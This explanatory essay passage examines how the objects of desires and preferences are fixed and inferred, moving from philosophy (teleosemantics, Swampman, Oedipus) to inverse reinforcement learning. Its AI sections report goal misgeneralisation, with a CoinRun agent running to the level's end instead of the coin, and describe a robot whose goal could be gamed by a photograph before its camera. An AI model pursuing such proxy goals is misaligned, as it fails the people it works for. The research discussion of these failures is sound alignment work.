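| to take in calories | there are calories on the left | yes |

Every row fits both definitions. The definitions require the belief and the desire to match, but they don't determine what either is about, just as the equation x = y doesn't determine the value of x.

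Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel think the circle is harmless as long as we have independent evidence about either the belief or the desire. If we knew that the rat wanted calories, for example, we could work out what it believed. Shojaeenejad replies that this would turn success semantics into advice on how to find out what someone wants, when it was supposed to say what makes it the case that they want it.

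### Can we start from the taste?

Shojaeenejad's own way out starts from what he calls immediate desires, the clearest examples of which are desires for one's own sensations. Imitation cherries may not be what someone wants if she wants cherries, but they do give her a cherry-like taste. If she wants that taste, then whatever makes the desire go away by giving her the taste also fulfils it, whether or not she believes that it does. We can then build up the rat's other attitudes in steps:

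1. The rat has an immediate desire for a sweet taste. Getting the taste quiets the desire and reinforces whatever the rat did to get it.
2. When the rat has this desire, some other state of its brain sends it to the left. Going left is more likely to succeed if something there will taste sweet, so that state is the belief that something on the left will taste sweet.
3. The rat may also want to open a door. This desire gets its object from what it would lead the rat to bring about if beliefs like the one in step 2 were true.

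This breaks the circle, and "a sweet taste" is a believable answer for a rat. But some pattern of activity in the rat's brain always comes with the taste and quiets the desire just as reliably, so we could equally say that the rat wants the brain activity. Shojaeenejad requires the mechanism that quiets an immediate desire to detect the desire's object directly. This seems to favour the brain activity, which is closer to that mechanism than the taste is.

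Some desires are also difficult to explain in terms of sensations. Sugar and saccharin do eventually feel different, because sugar relieves weakness after a long run. A belief that helps the rat both taste sweetness and feel less weak could therefore be about something more like sugar. But an exact duplicate of Ruth would give her mother all the same sensations as Ruth. If the mother's beliefs and desires got their content only from what helps produce those sensations, they would be about Ruth or the duplicate, rather than Ruth in particular. The mother wants Ruth to be safe, so the theory needs some other way to connect her desire to Ruth.

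### What the desire is there to do

Function-based theories, also called teleosemantics, place that connection in the past. Papineau holds that a desire is for the effect it has the biological function of producing. Animals still have hearts because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping blood is the heart's function. Similarly, a desire for food exists today because earlier desires of that kind led animals to eat. Learning within an animal's lifetime can also give a desire a function. Neither a shock nor a punch is part of why rats have a taste for sugar, so the theory excludes both.

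It can also separate some things that always occur together. Hearts thump whenever they pump, but the thumping did nothing to help animals survive, so it isn't the heart's function. But sweetness and calories both helped rats survive, because sweetness guided them to the right food and the calories kept them alive. Fodor illustrated this difficulty with a frog that snaps at any small, dark, moving thing and usually gets a fly. It isn't clear whether the state that makes the frog snap represents flies or small, dark, moving things.

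A further difficulty is deciding which of a desire's effects it is a desire for. Eating sugar puts glucose in the rat's blood, which keeps it alive, which lets it have offspring. All these effects helped the desire to spread, so they all seem to be its functions. Papineau answers with a test from Karen Neander. If no oxygen reaches someone's muscles, the lungs may be working perfectly and the heart may be at fault. But if the blood in the lungs gets no oxygen, the lungs themselves are malfunctioning, so putting oxygen into the blood is the function specific to them. Papineau argues in the same way that sexual desire is for sex and not for conception, since a failure to conceive may be the fault of some other part of the body.

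The test works less well for desires than for lungs, because a rat in an empty cage gets no sugar even though nothing is wrong with its desire. We could perhaps limit the test to rats that have sugar within reach and know where it is, but then we would have to say what the rat knows before we could say what it wants, which makes the account circular again.

Other function-based theories give different answers for the rat. On Ruth Millikan's theory, what a representation is about depends on what had to be the case when it helped the animal in the past. Sweetness without calories never nourished rats, so her approach suggests that the rat's state represents nourishment and that the rat mistakes saccharin for it. Neander's theory instead appeals to what the senses have the function of responding to. If the rat's tongue responds to sweetness whether or not calories come with it, the sensory state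 represents sweetness.

Paul Pietroski objects to Millikan's approach with an imaginary creature, the kimu. Kimu were colour-blind until a mutation allowed some of them to see red, which they enjoy so much that they climb a hill every morning to watch the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. Millikan accepts that on her theory the kimu's state represents a place with fewer snorf, not the colour red. Carolyn Price defends this on the ground that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill. But if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would walk straight up to it. A desire to see red would predict this behaviour, but a desire to avoid snorf would not, so Millikan's theory seems better at explaining why the desire spread than what it is for.

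Fred Dretske's version gives more detail about near and distant links. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them down to water without oxygen. They have only one way of finding it, so we can't say whether the magnets represent oxygen-free water or just magnetic north. Dretske suggested that an animal is different if it can keep learning new signs of the same thing. A rat can learn to find sugar by a smell, a light or the click of a dispenser, and there is no fixed list of such signs for the rat's internal state to represent instead of sugar. Barry Loewer objected that an animal stops learning when it dies, so there is a complete list. Even if Dretske is right, the click might be followed by saccharin as often as by sugar.

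People also have desires that no selection process has favoured. The woman's ancestors never wanted to keep lead out of a tap, and a desire for rain tomorrow does nothing to produce rain. Papineau can say that people build new desires from concepts they already have. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he then has to explain why some desires get their content from their own history and others from the concepts that make them up.

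### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that particles in a swamp collide by chance and form an exact physical replica of him. Swampman walks into town and asks for coffee just as Davidson would. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so function-based theories imply that his states have no functions and that he doesn't want coffee or anything else.

Everyone can agree that Swampman lacks some of Davidson's desires. He can't want to go home to his own wife, for instance, because he has no wife. It is much harder to believe that he wants nothing at all. Dretske tries to weaken this intuition by imagining a storm in a junkyard that happens to assemble a copy of his old car. The needle on the copy's "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the level in its tank. Nobody designed the gauge to do anything, so it isn't failing to do what it should, and it isn't broken. One could accept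 this about a fuel gauge and still doubt that Swampman wants nothing when he says he is thirsty.

Papineau used to reply to the Swampman objection that a good theory may overrule intuitions. Then a student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him whether it would be all right to kill Swamppeople and eat them. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, Papineau agrees that it would be wrong but argues that the case doesn't matter to the theory. Someone dying of thirst in an alien desert would gladly drink XYZ, but that doesn't show that water isn't H2O. Teleosemantics is likewise a claim about what plays the role of desires in the actual world, where there are no Swamppeople. Papineau accepts that the theory would be false if there were plenty of them.

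This reply protects the theory, but Papineau also concedes that we care about the role a state plays, not its history. Anyone who met Swampman and wanted to help him would still have to work out what he wanted, and he has no history of selection that could help them do so.

Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, takes a middle position. He argues that Swampman has no contentful states at first but soon acquires them through contact with his surroundings. If a fly buzzes around him, he follows it with his eyes and waves it away, and by then his states are about the fly. If he were moved at every instant to a different planet, each with its own fly-like insects, his states wouldn't be about any of them. On Whyte's theory, Swampman has desires even sooner, because what he desires depends only on what would reinforce his behaviour. He could want a cup of coffee even if he dissolved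 before anyone poured it, because the coffee would have reinforced his behaviour.

### Theories without a history

Fodor's own solution, asymmetric dependence, doesn't appeal to history either. Crumpled paper can cause the "cat" representation only because cats cause it. If cats didn't cause it, paper wouldn't, but cats would still cause it if paper didn't. According to Fodor, this asymmetry is why the representation is about cats. A desire for a cat uses the same representation as a belief about cats, but in a different role, so the theory doesn't have to explain the content of beliefs by desires and the content of desires by beliefs.

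If we apply this test to the rat, its response to saccharin doesn't seem to depend on its response to sugar. Both work by tasting sweet, and if we altered the rat's tongue so that it no longer responded to sugar, it might still respond to saccharin. So the rat's representation is probably about sweetness. But sweet things affect the rat only by making certain nerves fire, so by the same reasoning the representation seems to be about the nerves. Applying the test to whatever quiets a desire doesn't rescue Russell's view either, because a punch would take away someone's appetite whether or not apples did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that Fodor's theory is about "intact" perceivers, and explaining what that means may require the biological functions he wanted to avoid.

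Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett, hold that a rat wants sugar if that is part of the interpretation that makes the best overall sense of everything the rat does. Shojaeenejad discusses Dennett's example of a thermostat, which could just as well control a lamp or a water tank, so nothing about it makes its state a belief about temperature. If we also enable it to order fuel and pursue other goals, fewer interpretations will fit its behaviour.

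People do far more than thermostats, so we can usually interpret their desires more precisely. Suppose a woman with diabetes feels her blood sugar dropping and asks for something sweet. She picks up a diet lemonade, which is sweet, but puts it back after checking the label and asks for the ordinary kind. This makes sense only if she wants sugar. A rat that has drunk from one bottle all its life gives us much less behavior to interpret. If two interpretations make equally good sense of everything it does and would do, an interpretationist will say there is no fact about which is right.

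### Training in place of natural selection

Some AI alignment researchers have adopted a more general form of teleosemantics, on which a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. This explains why a map is about a town and the town isn't about the map, even though each carries the same information about the other. The mapmaker changes the map to fit the town. In an AI system, the optimising process is training. Since desires have the opposite direction of fit, the view naturally extends to say that a system's goal is whatever training has optimised it to bring about.

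The cleaning robot raises the same problem as the frog. If training rewarded pictures of a clean room, and the pictures were always accurate, then training optimised the robot to produce both clean rooms and pictures of clean rooms. We could say that the robot's goal is clean rooms because that is what its builders wanted when they set up the training, but then we have to ask what makes the builders' desire about rooms.

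One reply is that the optimiser doesn't always have to be a mind. The builders' own desires come from evolution and learning, which can be explained without anyone else's intentions. This stops the regress, but evolution and learning are the same processes that left it open whether the rat wants sugar or sweetness. The robot's goal also depends on which optimiser we choose. Hanging a photograph in front of the camera achieves the goal if the goal is whatever raised the robot's score in training, but it is a malfunction if the goal is what the builders designed the robot for.

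### Desires with no definite object

*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* judges that thirty years of work on function-based theories have not satisfactorily answered the charge of indeterminacy. Perhaps some desires have no definite object. Papineau says something similar about frogs, whose brains have separate channels for catching prey, avoiding obstacles and escaping threats, but no general store of beliefs that could serve many different desires. He suggests that one signal can mean "fly" to the system that catches prey and "stomach-filler" to the larger system that swallows it. He thinks that creatures with a real system of beliefs and desires have more definite aims. A rat may well have such a system, but that needn't settle whether it wants sugar or sweetness.

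Even if the rat's desire is indeterminate, plain water won't fulfil it. We can call a desire definitely fulfilled if the outcome fulfils it on every reasonable interpretation, definitely unfulfilled if the outcome fulfils it on none, and neither if the outcome fulfils it on only some. Sugar water then definitely fulfils the rat's desire, but saccharin fulfils it on only some interpretations. The rat's desire therefore differs from a desire for sugar-or-saccharin, which saccharin would definitely fulfil.

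A keeper who wants to please the rat can give it sugar water without deciding which theory is right. If she has only saccharin and a tasteless powder full of calories, she may have to choose on other grounds, such as which is better for the rat, because there may be no fact about which it wanted. If a child asks her for "something sweet", she can offer honey or diet lemonade and fetch the one the child picks, although the child may not have wanted one more than the other until she asked.

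## Can behaviour show what a preference is about?

Even when there is a fact about what someone wants, other people may not be able to tell what it is from her behaviour. Babies have to rely on behaviour because they can't ask. Woodward (1998), in *Infants selectively encode the goal object of an actor's reach*, showed babies a hand that kept reaching for one of two toys, for example a ball on the left rather than a bear on the right. Once the babies had lost interest, Woodward switched the toys round. The hand then reached either for the ball in its new place or for the bear in the ball's old place.

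Babies tend to look longer at things that surprise them. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand took the other toy than when it went to the other side. Six-month-olds did the same, and five-month-olds did so more weakly. Nine-month-olds did not show this pattern when a rod about the size of an arm, rather than a hand, touched the toy.

The reaches the babies had watched at the start fitted two explanations equally well:

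| What the person wants | Reach before the switch | Reach after the switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ball | to the ball, on the left | to the ball, on the right |
| Whatever is on the left | to the ball, on the left | to the bear, on the left |

Nothing the babies saw during the experiment showed that the person was reaching for the ball rather than for its location, so they must have already expected people to reach for objects and not places. They could have been wrong in this case, because the person may only have been following Woodward's instructions.

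Spaepen and Spelke (2007), in *Will any doll do?*, found that 12-month-olds who had watched a woman reach for a doll rather than a truck expected her to choose a different doll over a different truck. But if she had chosen between two trucks, they had no expectation about which truck she would take next. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) point out that taking one toy and leaving another could also mean that the person wants to avoid the second toy. According to *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world*, babies who see a hand reach for a toy with no other toy present often don't expect it to choose that toy later, which is reasonable, since the person hasn't turned anything down.

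### The same test for machines

Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, turned Woodward's experiment into a test for learning systems. In eight short animations, a simple shape moves to the same one of two objects, which stays in roughly the same place. Then the objects swap places. A system passes if it rates the shape moving to the same object in its new place as less surprising than the shape moving to the other object. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

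Three neural networks trained on about 8,000 episodes in which a shape kept choosing the same object wherever it was, but both objects were always right beside the shape. The networks scored 26.3, 47.6 and 48.3 per cent. The worst did worse than guessing because it had learned that shapes prefer particular places. The other two mostly predicted that the shape would go to whichever object was nearer.

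Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, showed the animations to 11-month-olds in two experiments, with 24 and 48 babies. In both, the babies looked longer when the shape went to the other object, although the second result was only just statistically significant. But they failed another test, showing no more surprise when a shape abandoned an object it could still reach than when a barrier blocked the way to it.

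Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, reached 99.7 per cent on the same task with a program built on the assumption that each shape has stable preferences among objects and moves fairly efficiently towards the ones it prefers. The program's hypotheses don't include a preference for a place, and it receives the objects' positions directly instead of inferring them from video. Its score therefore shows how useful the assumption is, but not how a system could learn it.

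Later systems have learned more for themselves. *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* reports that a video transformer, a newer kind of network, matches babies more closely but tends to exploit shortcuts. In *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, Treger and Ullman (2025) trained networks on scenes where people and animals followed an object while things like suitcases repeated their old path. With 320 examples, a network given the label "animate" or "inanimate" for each actor predicted perfectly, while one without the labels reached about 80 per cent accuracy.

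*Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes a harder test, in which a model has to infer what someone wearing a recording device is trying to do. People choosing from a list of goals were right 93 per cent of the time, and the best model was right 84 per cent of the time. When models had to suggest goals themselves, only 55 per cent of their suggestions were relevant. Newer models probably do better. But a system that matched people perfectly on such tests would only be making the same judgements as people, who have to guess when two goals fit equally well.

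### Why more of the same evidence doesn't help

Suppose D is everything an observer has seen. By Bayes' rule, her odds between the two explanations of the reaches should be

P(ball | D) / P(left | D) = [P(D | ball) / P(D | left)] × [P(ball) / P(left)].

If both explanations predict the same reaches, the fraction in the first square brackets is 1, so she ends up with the odds she started with, even after a thousand more reaches for a ball on the left.

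Two features often coincide in most choices but not all, so evidence about which one a person cares about accumulates slowly. If the quickest route is usually also the cheapest, for instance, most trips don't show whether a traveller cares about time or money. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they simulated travellers choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's.

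### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play it by rewarding it for getting the coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. Then they put the coin somewhere else. The agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which happens when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

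The rewards had fitted "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" equally well. Anyone watching the training would have seen the agent reliably get the coin, but couldn't have told which of the two it had learned. Even the test leaves some doubt, because the agent may have learned just to keep moving right, rather than to reach the right-hand end. Placing the coin randomly in only 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

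In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues study what happens when such levels are rare. Suppose the coin is somewhere else in one level out of 1,000, and an agent loses one point for missing it. An agent that always runs to the end then loses only 0.001 points per level on average, so training for a high average score may never correct it. The researchers propose training for low worst-case regret, where regret is the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's actual score. The agent's regret on the unusual level is a full point, however rare that level is.

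"Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret" proves that goal misgeneralisation can persist when training nearly maximises the average score, but not when it nearly minimises the worst-case regret. In the paper's experiments with simple grid worlds, existing methods based on regret were more robust, although they didn't always find the best behaviour. Training on regret only helps if the two goals call for different behaviour in some of the possible levels. CoinRun's designers could easily have created such levels by moving the coin, because they knew they wanted the agent to get it. An assistant learning what a woman wants from her behaviour doesn't know in advance which possible goals it should tell apart.

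### Rewards that behaviour can't tell apart

As Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that inverse reinforcement learning has no unique answer, because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. The simplest is a reward of 0 for everything, which makes every way of acting equally good. The result holds even if the observer knows exactly how the world responds to each action and what the person would do in every situation, and correctly assumes that she always acts optimally.

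A less trivial example adds rewards that cancel out. Give each state s of the world any number Φ(s), and whenever the person moves from s to s′, add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to her reward, where γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. On a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions come to

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + … = −Φ(s₀).

The value of every path from s₀ changes by the same amount, so the person's choices stay the same. A woman who just likes coffee would behave exactly like one who also gets a thrill on entering the café and loses it (adjusted for discounting) when she leaves.

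In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues work out what different kinds of evidence leave undetermined about a person's rewards. They assume unlimited data and an observer who knows how her choices depend on her rewards. One common assumption is that she chooses better actions more often but sometimes makes mistakes, and that the mistakes show how much she cares. The observer can then work out her rewards, but can't rule out additions like the one above or tell how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes.

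Suppose a vending machine gives tea or coffee with equal probability. If a woman uses it, we may learn that a drink from it is worth 5 to her on average, but she could value tea at 10 and coffee at 0, or both at 5. The difference doesn't matter until the machine is changed to give only coffee.

All these results also take the list of states for granted. If the list records whether the CoinRun character has reached the end but not whether it has the coin, no reward function over those states can express what the designers wanted.

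### Values or mistakes?

If a man keeps losing at chess, he may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann turn this into a general result in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour. If π is what she would do in every situation, any pair with p(R) = π fits her perfectly. These pairs all do:

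| Reward function | Planner | What the pair implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean water, a healthy daughter and so on | Sensible, with ordinary human biases | She wants what we think she wants |
| 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Always picks the highest reward | She never makes a mistake |
| −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Always picks the lowest reward | She gets everything wrong |
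| 0 for everything | Produces her behaviour whatever the rewards are | She wants nothing |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible pair is probably more complex than the last three, so choosing the simplest pair would probably not pick it out. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. We can calculate π from any pair, so no pair can be much simpler than π. Adding a few lines to a program for π turns it into any of the last three pairs, so those pairs are about as simple as a pair can be. The program for the sensible pair also has to specify which parts of her behaviour are mistakes.

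The proof assumes that the observer knows everything the person would do, allows any planner, and can choose between explanations only by their simplicity. In practice we don't allow every planner. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest assuming that people make reasonable use of limited time and attention. This would exclude a woman who gets everything wrong, and it would give more weight to decisions she has thought about for longer. The assumption seems sensible, but we couldn't have learned it from her behaviour alone, since her behaviour fits the other pairs too.

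### Taking means for ends

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. If she prefers the taste, her assistant should cook vegetables more often, but if she wants to be healthy, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

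A common way of learning rewards makes this mistake systematically. A person compares two short clips of behaviour, and a program looks for rewards that give the clip she chose the higher total. But people also think about what will happen after the clip ends. Marklund and colleagues prove that the program learns each state's value instead of its reward if each clip shows a single step, unlimited data links all the states, and people take into account the future they expect. A state's value includes all the reward that the person expects to follow from it.

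Their main example has three states, which we can illustrate with a woman who loves a singer. On any ordinary day there is a 1 in 100 chance that tickets will go on sale the next day. She then spends a day in an unpleasant queue, goes to the concert the day after, and returns to ordinary life. If her true rewards are as in the table, the program learns the following:

| Day | True reward | Learned reward, counting an ordinary day as 0 |
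| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary day | 0 | 0 |
| Queueing | −1 | 97 |
| Concert | 100 | 99 |

If she goes to every concert, her true reward averages about 0.97 per day. If she could stay in the queue forever, it would be −1 per day. But by the learned rewards, going to every concert is worth about 1.9 per day and staying in the queue is worth 97 per day, so an assistant that maximised the learned rewards would keep her in the queue. A much smaller error would have the same effect. If the program's only mistake were to give queueing a reward of 5, staying in the queue would score 5 per day and going to every concert about 1.

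The mistake does this much harm only when people can't easily reach the end often and can stay at an unpleasant step on the way to it. With longer clips, the program learns a mixture of reward and value. Still, Marklund and colleagues describe a similar case in practice, in which an agent that learned the game *Montezuma's Revenge* from such rewards stayed at the top of a ladder indefinitely instead of going on to the key it needed.

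### Goals and beliefs

The woman queues only because she believes there will be a concert. If the singer has cancelled and the woman hasn't heard, she will still queue, and an assistant that knows about the cancellation should tell her instead of saving her a place.

Beliefs can also hide how much someone cares. Say that one woman values removing the lead from her water at 10 and is 90 per cent sure that a certain filter will do it, while another values it at 20 but is only 45 per cent sure. The filter is worth the same to both:

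0.9 × 10 = 0.45 × 20 = 9.

Two women will pay the same price for a filter. If a laboratory then proves that the filter works, the first will pay up to 10 and the second up to 20. So an observer can separate their goals from their beliefs by seeing how their choices change when they learn something.

### Wants that make no difference to choices

People also want things that they can't influence. Parfit, who wanted a stranger to recover, could do nothing about it. Suppose that X happens with probability q whatever a person does, and that X is worth k to her, independently of everything else she cares about. Then the value of each of her options a is

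V(a) = (the value of everything else, given a) + q × k.

The term q × k is the same for every option, so it cancels when she compares them. She could care a great deal about X, or want it not to happen, and still make the same choices.

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx argues that an AI should infer people's values from their other values as well as from their behaviour. If a mother buys a water filter because she wants her daughter to be healthy, she presumably also wants the pipes at her daughter's school to be safe, even if she has no say over them. This inference works well for closely connected desires, but someone who has never bought a filter may also care about the school's pipes.

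### What would settle it?

An observer could vary the person's situation, ask her what she wants, or rely on what people are generally like. These remedies work for different problems:

| Ambiguity | Varied situations | Asking | Knowledge of people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Features that always go together | Works if the observer separates them | Works if the observer asks about the right features | Suggests the likelier one |
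| How rewards divide between chance outcomes | Works if the odds change | Usually works | Helps a little |
| Values or mistakes | Doesn't work alone | Doesn't work alone | Necessary |
| Means or ends | Works if the means no longer leads to the end | Usually works | Helps |
| Goals or beliefs | Works if the person learns something new | Usually works | Helps |
| Wants that make no difference to choices | Works only if she gains some influence | Usually works | Helps with connected desires |

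Varying the situation gives the clearest evidence, but the observer has to think of the right variation. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes tests in which a system infers someone's preferences from where they go to eat, while researchers vary which restaurants are open. We learn more if a man walks past an open pizzeria to a noodle bar than if the noodle bar is the only place open. With real people, some variations would be impossible or cruel, such as putting lead in a family's water to find out whether they care about more than its taste.

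Asking people what they want is usually easier, and it can reveal wants that no choice would. But answers are behaviour too, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies to them. Someone who gets everything wrong would also say the opposite of what she means, and we have to assume that people mostly don't. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) notes that language models tend to make assumptions too early in a conversation. An assistant that has already decided that Alice loves vegetables may ask her which vegetables she wants and never find out about the ice cream.

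Woodward's babies relied on knowledge of people, which is usually right. But it can mislead an observer about someone unusual, or someone in an unusual situation. For example, a woman who always takes the aisle seat at the cinema wants a place and not a particular chair, so if the staff rearranged the chairs, she wouldn't follow hers to the middle of the row.

None of these remedies would show whether Oscar wants H2O or XYZ if the observer studied only Oscar, because his twin would choose and answer exactly as he does.

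## How finely should the objects of preference be divided?

In the Greek legend, Oedipus grows up with adoptive parents and believes they are his biological parents. He wants to marry Jocasta, the widowed queen of Thebes, without knowing that she is his mother, and the thought of marrying his mother horrifies him. Someone who knew all this, and everything Oedipus would do and say before the wedding, would still have to decide whether his desire and his horror are about the same marriage or two different ones.

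Philosophers often treat the object of a preference as the set of possible worlds in which the person gets what he wants. On that view, marrying Jocasta and marrying his mother are the same object of preference for Oedipus, because he does one in exactly the worlds in which he does the other. (This assumes that nobody could have had a different biological mother, which many philosophers accept.) A utility function would then have to assign both the same number, although he longs to marry Jocasta and dreads marrying his mother.

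Names raise the same problem without that assumption. George Orwell's real name was Eric Blair, so "George Orwell is an author" and "Eric Blair is an author" are true in the same worlds. Mahtani (2017) points out in *Philosophy of Language for Decision Theory Part 1* that a rational person could still have different preferences about the two.

### Opaque contexts

If Oedipus married Jocasta, and Jocasta was his mother, then he married his mother. But we can't argue in the same way from "Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta" to "Oedipus wanted to marry his mother". The place after "wanted to marry" is an opaque context, where swapping two expressions for the same person can turn a true sentence into a false one.

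The second sentence does have a true reading. A servant who knew the secret might say "He wants to marry his own mother!", meaning that she is the woman he wants to marry. This is the de re reading, which leaves out how Oedipus thinks of her.

In 1956 W. V. Quine pointed out a similar ambiguity in "I want a sloop" (a sailing boat with one mast). The speaker may want a particular sloop, or he may just want what Quine called "relief from slooplessness", which any sloop would provide.

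We can know which sloop a man wants without knowing how he thinks of it. He might want the sloop he saw at anchor last night and refuse the one his neighbour is selling, without realising that they are the same sloop.

Some philosophers deny that belief reports are opaque. They would say that anyone who believes Orwell was a writer also believes that Blair was, but may not recognise the belief when someone puts it in those words. Mahtani (2024), in *Precis of The Objects of Credence*, considers several ways of extending this view to degrees of belief, and argues that each either reintroduces opacity or has serious problems. One of Mahtani's reasons for accepting opacity comes from betting and choice. Someone who doesn't know that Orwell was Blair might pay 80p for a ticket worth £1 if Orwell was a writer, but only 10p for one worth £1 if Blair was. The tickets pay out in the same worlds,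 so we can't explain the difference in price without taking account of the names.

### Lemonade in hot weather

Savage's decision theory puts no limit on how finely we can describe outcomes, but it requires a lot of detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone deciding whether to buy lemonade or cocoa for the weekend. Savage assumes that an outcome is equally desirable whatever state the world is in. "I drink lemonade" doesn't meet this assumption, since lemonade is nicer on a hot day. The outcome has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather", and if it matters who else is there, the description must include that.

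The extra detail makes another of Savage's assumptions harder to accept, namely that people have preferences over every possible way of assigning outcomes to states. One of these assigns "I drink lemonade in hot weather" to the state in which the weather is cold. Nobody could choose such an act, and it is hard to see how anyone could have a preference about it. Adding more detail to the outcomes creates more of these impossible acts.

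### The value of drinking milk

Richard Jeffrey avoided this problem in 1965 by making propositions the objects of both belief and desire. "It rains", "I drink lemonade" and "I buy lemonade" are all propositions, and the last is special only because the person can make it true. A proposition doesn't have to mention everything that matters. Its desirability is an average over the ways it could come true, weighted by how likely each would be:

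Des(A) = Σ P(w | A) × u(w).

The sum runs over all possible worlds w. P(w | A) is how likely the person thinks w is if A is true, and u(w) is how much w is worth to her.

Suppose a woman is thinking of drinking some milk. She is 95 per cent sure that it is fresh, in which case drinking it is worth 10 to her. If it is spoiled, drinking it is worth −20. We can group the worlds into these two kinds:

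Des(she drinks milk) = 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5.

If going without milk is worth 0, she should drink it. This holds as long as she thinks the chance that it is fresh is above two thirds, because at two thirds the average value of drinking it is 0.

Suppose she takes a mouthful and the milk is spoiled. The proposition that was worth 8.5 to her has come true, but she has ended up with −20. So a high desirability doesn't guarantee that she will be pleased with every way of getting what she chose. This agrees with what Grant and Phillips-Brown conclude from the case of Millie, who wants milk but has no desire that drinking spoiled milk would satisfy. They suggest that the desire's satisfaction condition is a narrower proposition, perhaps that she drinks fresh milk.

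One objection is that Millie does have a desire that any milk would satisfy, but that her disgust is stronger. Grant and Phillips-Brown reply with a case that involves no opposing desire. Trina's neighbour has put up a full-size plastic replica of Michelangelo's *David*, and she wants a tree planted in her garden by the end of the day to hide it. The only trees she can get are bonsais. She wouldn't mind if someone offered to plant one for her, but she wouldn't care either, so she does nothing. Fear of bankruptcy might stop someone who wants a Porsche from buying one, but nothing comparable stops Trina from planting a bonsai.

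Trina probably wants a tree only to hide the statue. That explains why a bonsai is no use to her, but it doesn't show, as someone might object, that a bonsai would give her what she wants.

Millie's example also shows that Jeffrey's number doesn't measure wanting in the everyday sense. With the same utilities, drinking milk is worth about −20 to her because she knows her milk is spoiled, but she still wants some. Perhaps she is setting aside what is in her refrigerator and thinking of milk as it usually is. An assistant that relied on the −20 would conclude that she doesn't want milk, when it should offer to buy a fresh carton.

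It would also be a mistake to drop details from what someone says she wants. Grant and Phillips-Brown mention that "I want to die quickly" doesn't imply "I want to die". Jeffrey's formula can explain this, because it makes the value of dying an average of the values of a quick death and a slow one. A quick death may be much better than a slow one, but if both are far worse than staying alive, their average is too.

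### Desires that lapse

Some desires seem to matter only while the person still has them. Shaw (2019), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, discusses Tom, who wants to eat but then loses his appetite. He might eat anyway to avoid offending his host, or he might go to bed. Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley think it would be wrong to say that his earlier desire was satisfied in the first case or frustrated in the second.

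We might try to get this result by describing the object of the desire more carefully:

| What Tom wanted | He loses his appetite and eats anyway | He loses his appetite and goes to bed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To eat | satisfied | frustrated |
| To eat if he still wants to | satisfied | satisfied |
| To eat while he still wants to | frustrated | frustrated |

None of these sets of worlds works. The second would even let us satisfy Tom's desire with a pill that took away his appetite. No other set will help, because every world is either in the set or outside it, and McDaniel and Bradley want a third possibility. They therefore give each desire two contents, what the person wants and a condition. If the condition fails, the desire is cancelled rather than satisfied or frustrated.

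Shaw thinks this is unnecessary, because "satisfied" is ambiguous. It can mean that what the person wanted has come true, or that the desire has ended in its normal way, as hunger does when someone eats. If Tom eats out of politeness, what he wanted has come true, but his hunger can't end in the normal way because it is already over. Once we separate the two senses, there is no contradiction to explain.

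Shaw suggests that the real difference between desires like Tom's and other desires is in the reasons they provide. If someone wanted to swim by moonlight but no longer finds the idea appealing, his old desire gives nobody a reason to take him swimming. But if Alice wanted David Bowie's "Heroes" played at her funeral, her executor has a reason to play it even though she no longer wants anything. Shaw leaves open why some desires still provide reasons after the person no longer has them.

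Shaw's account is simpler, and it avoids giving every desire a second content. But an assistant that has booked a table for Tom needs to know whether to cancel the booking if he stops being hungry. Neither "Tom eats at eight" nor any number we attach to it contains that information.

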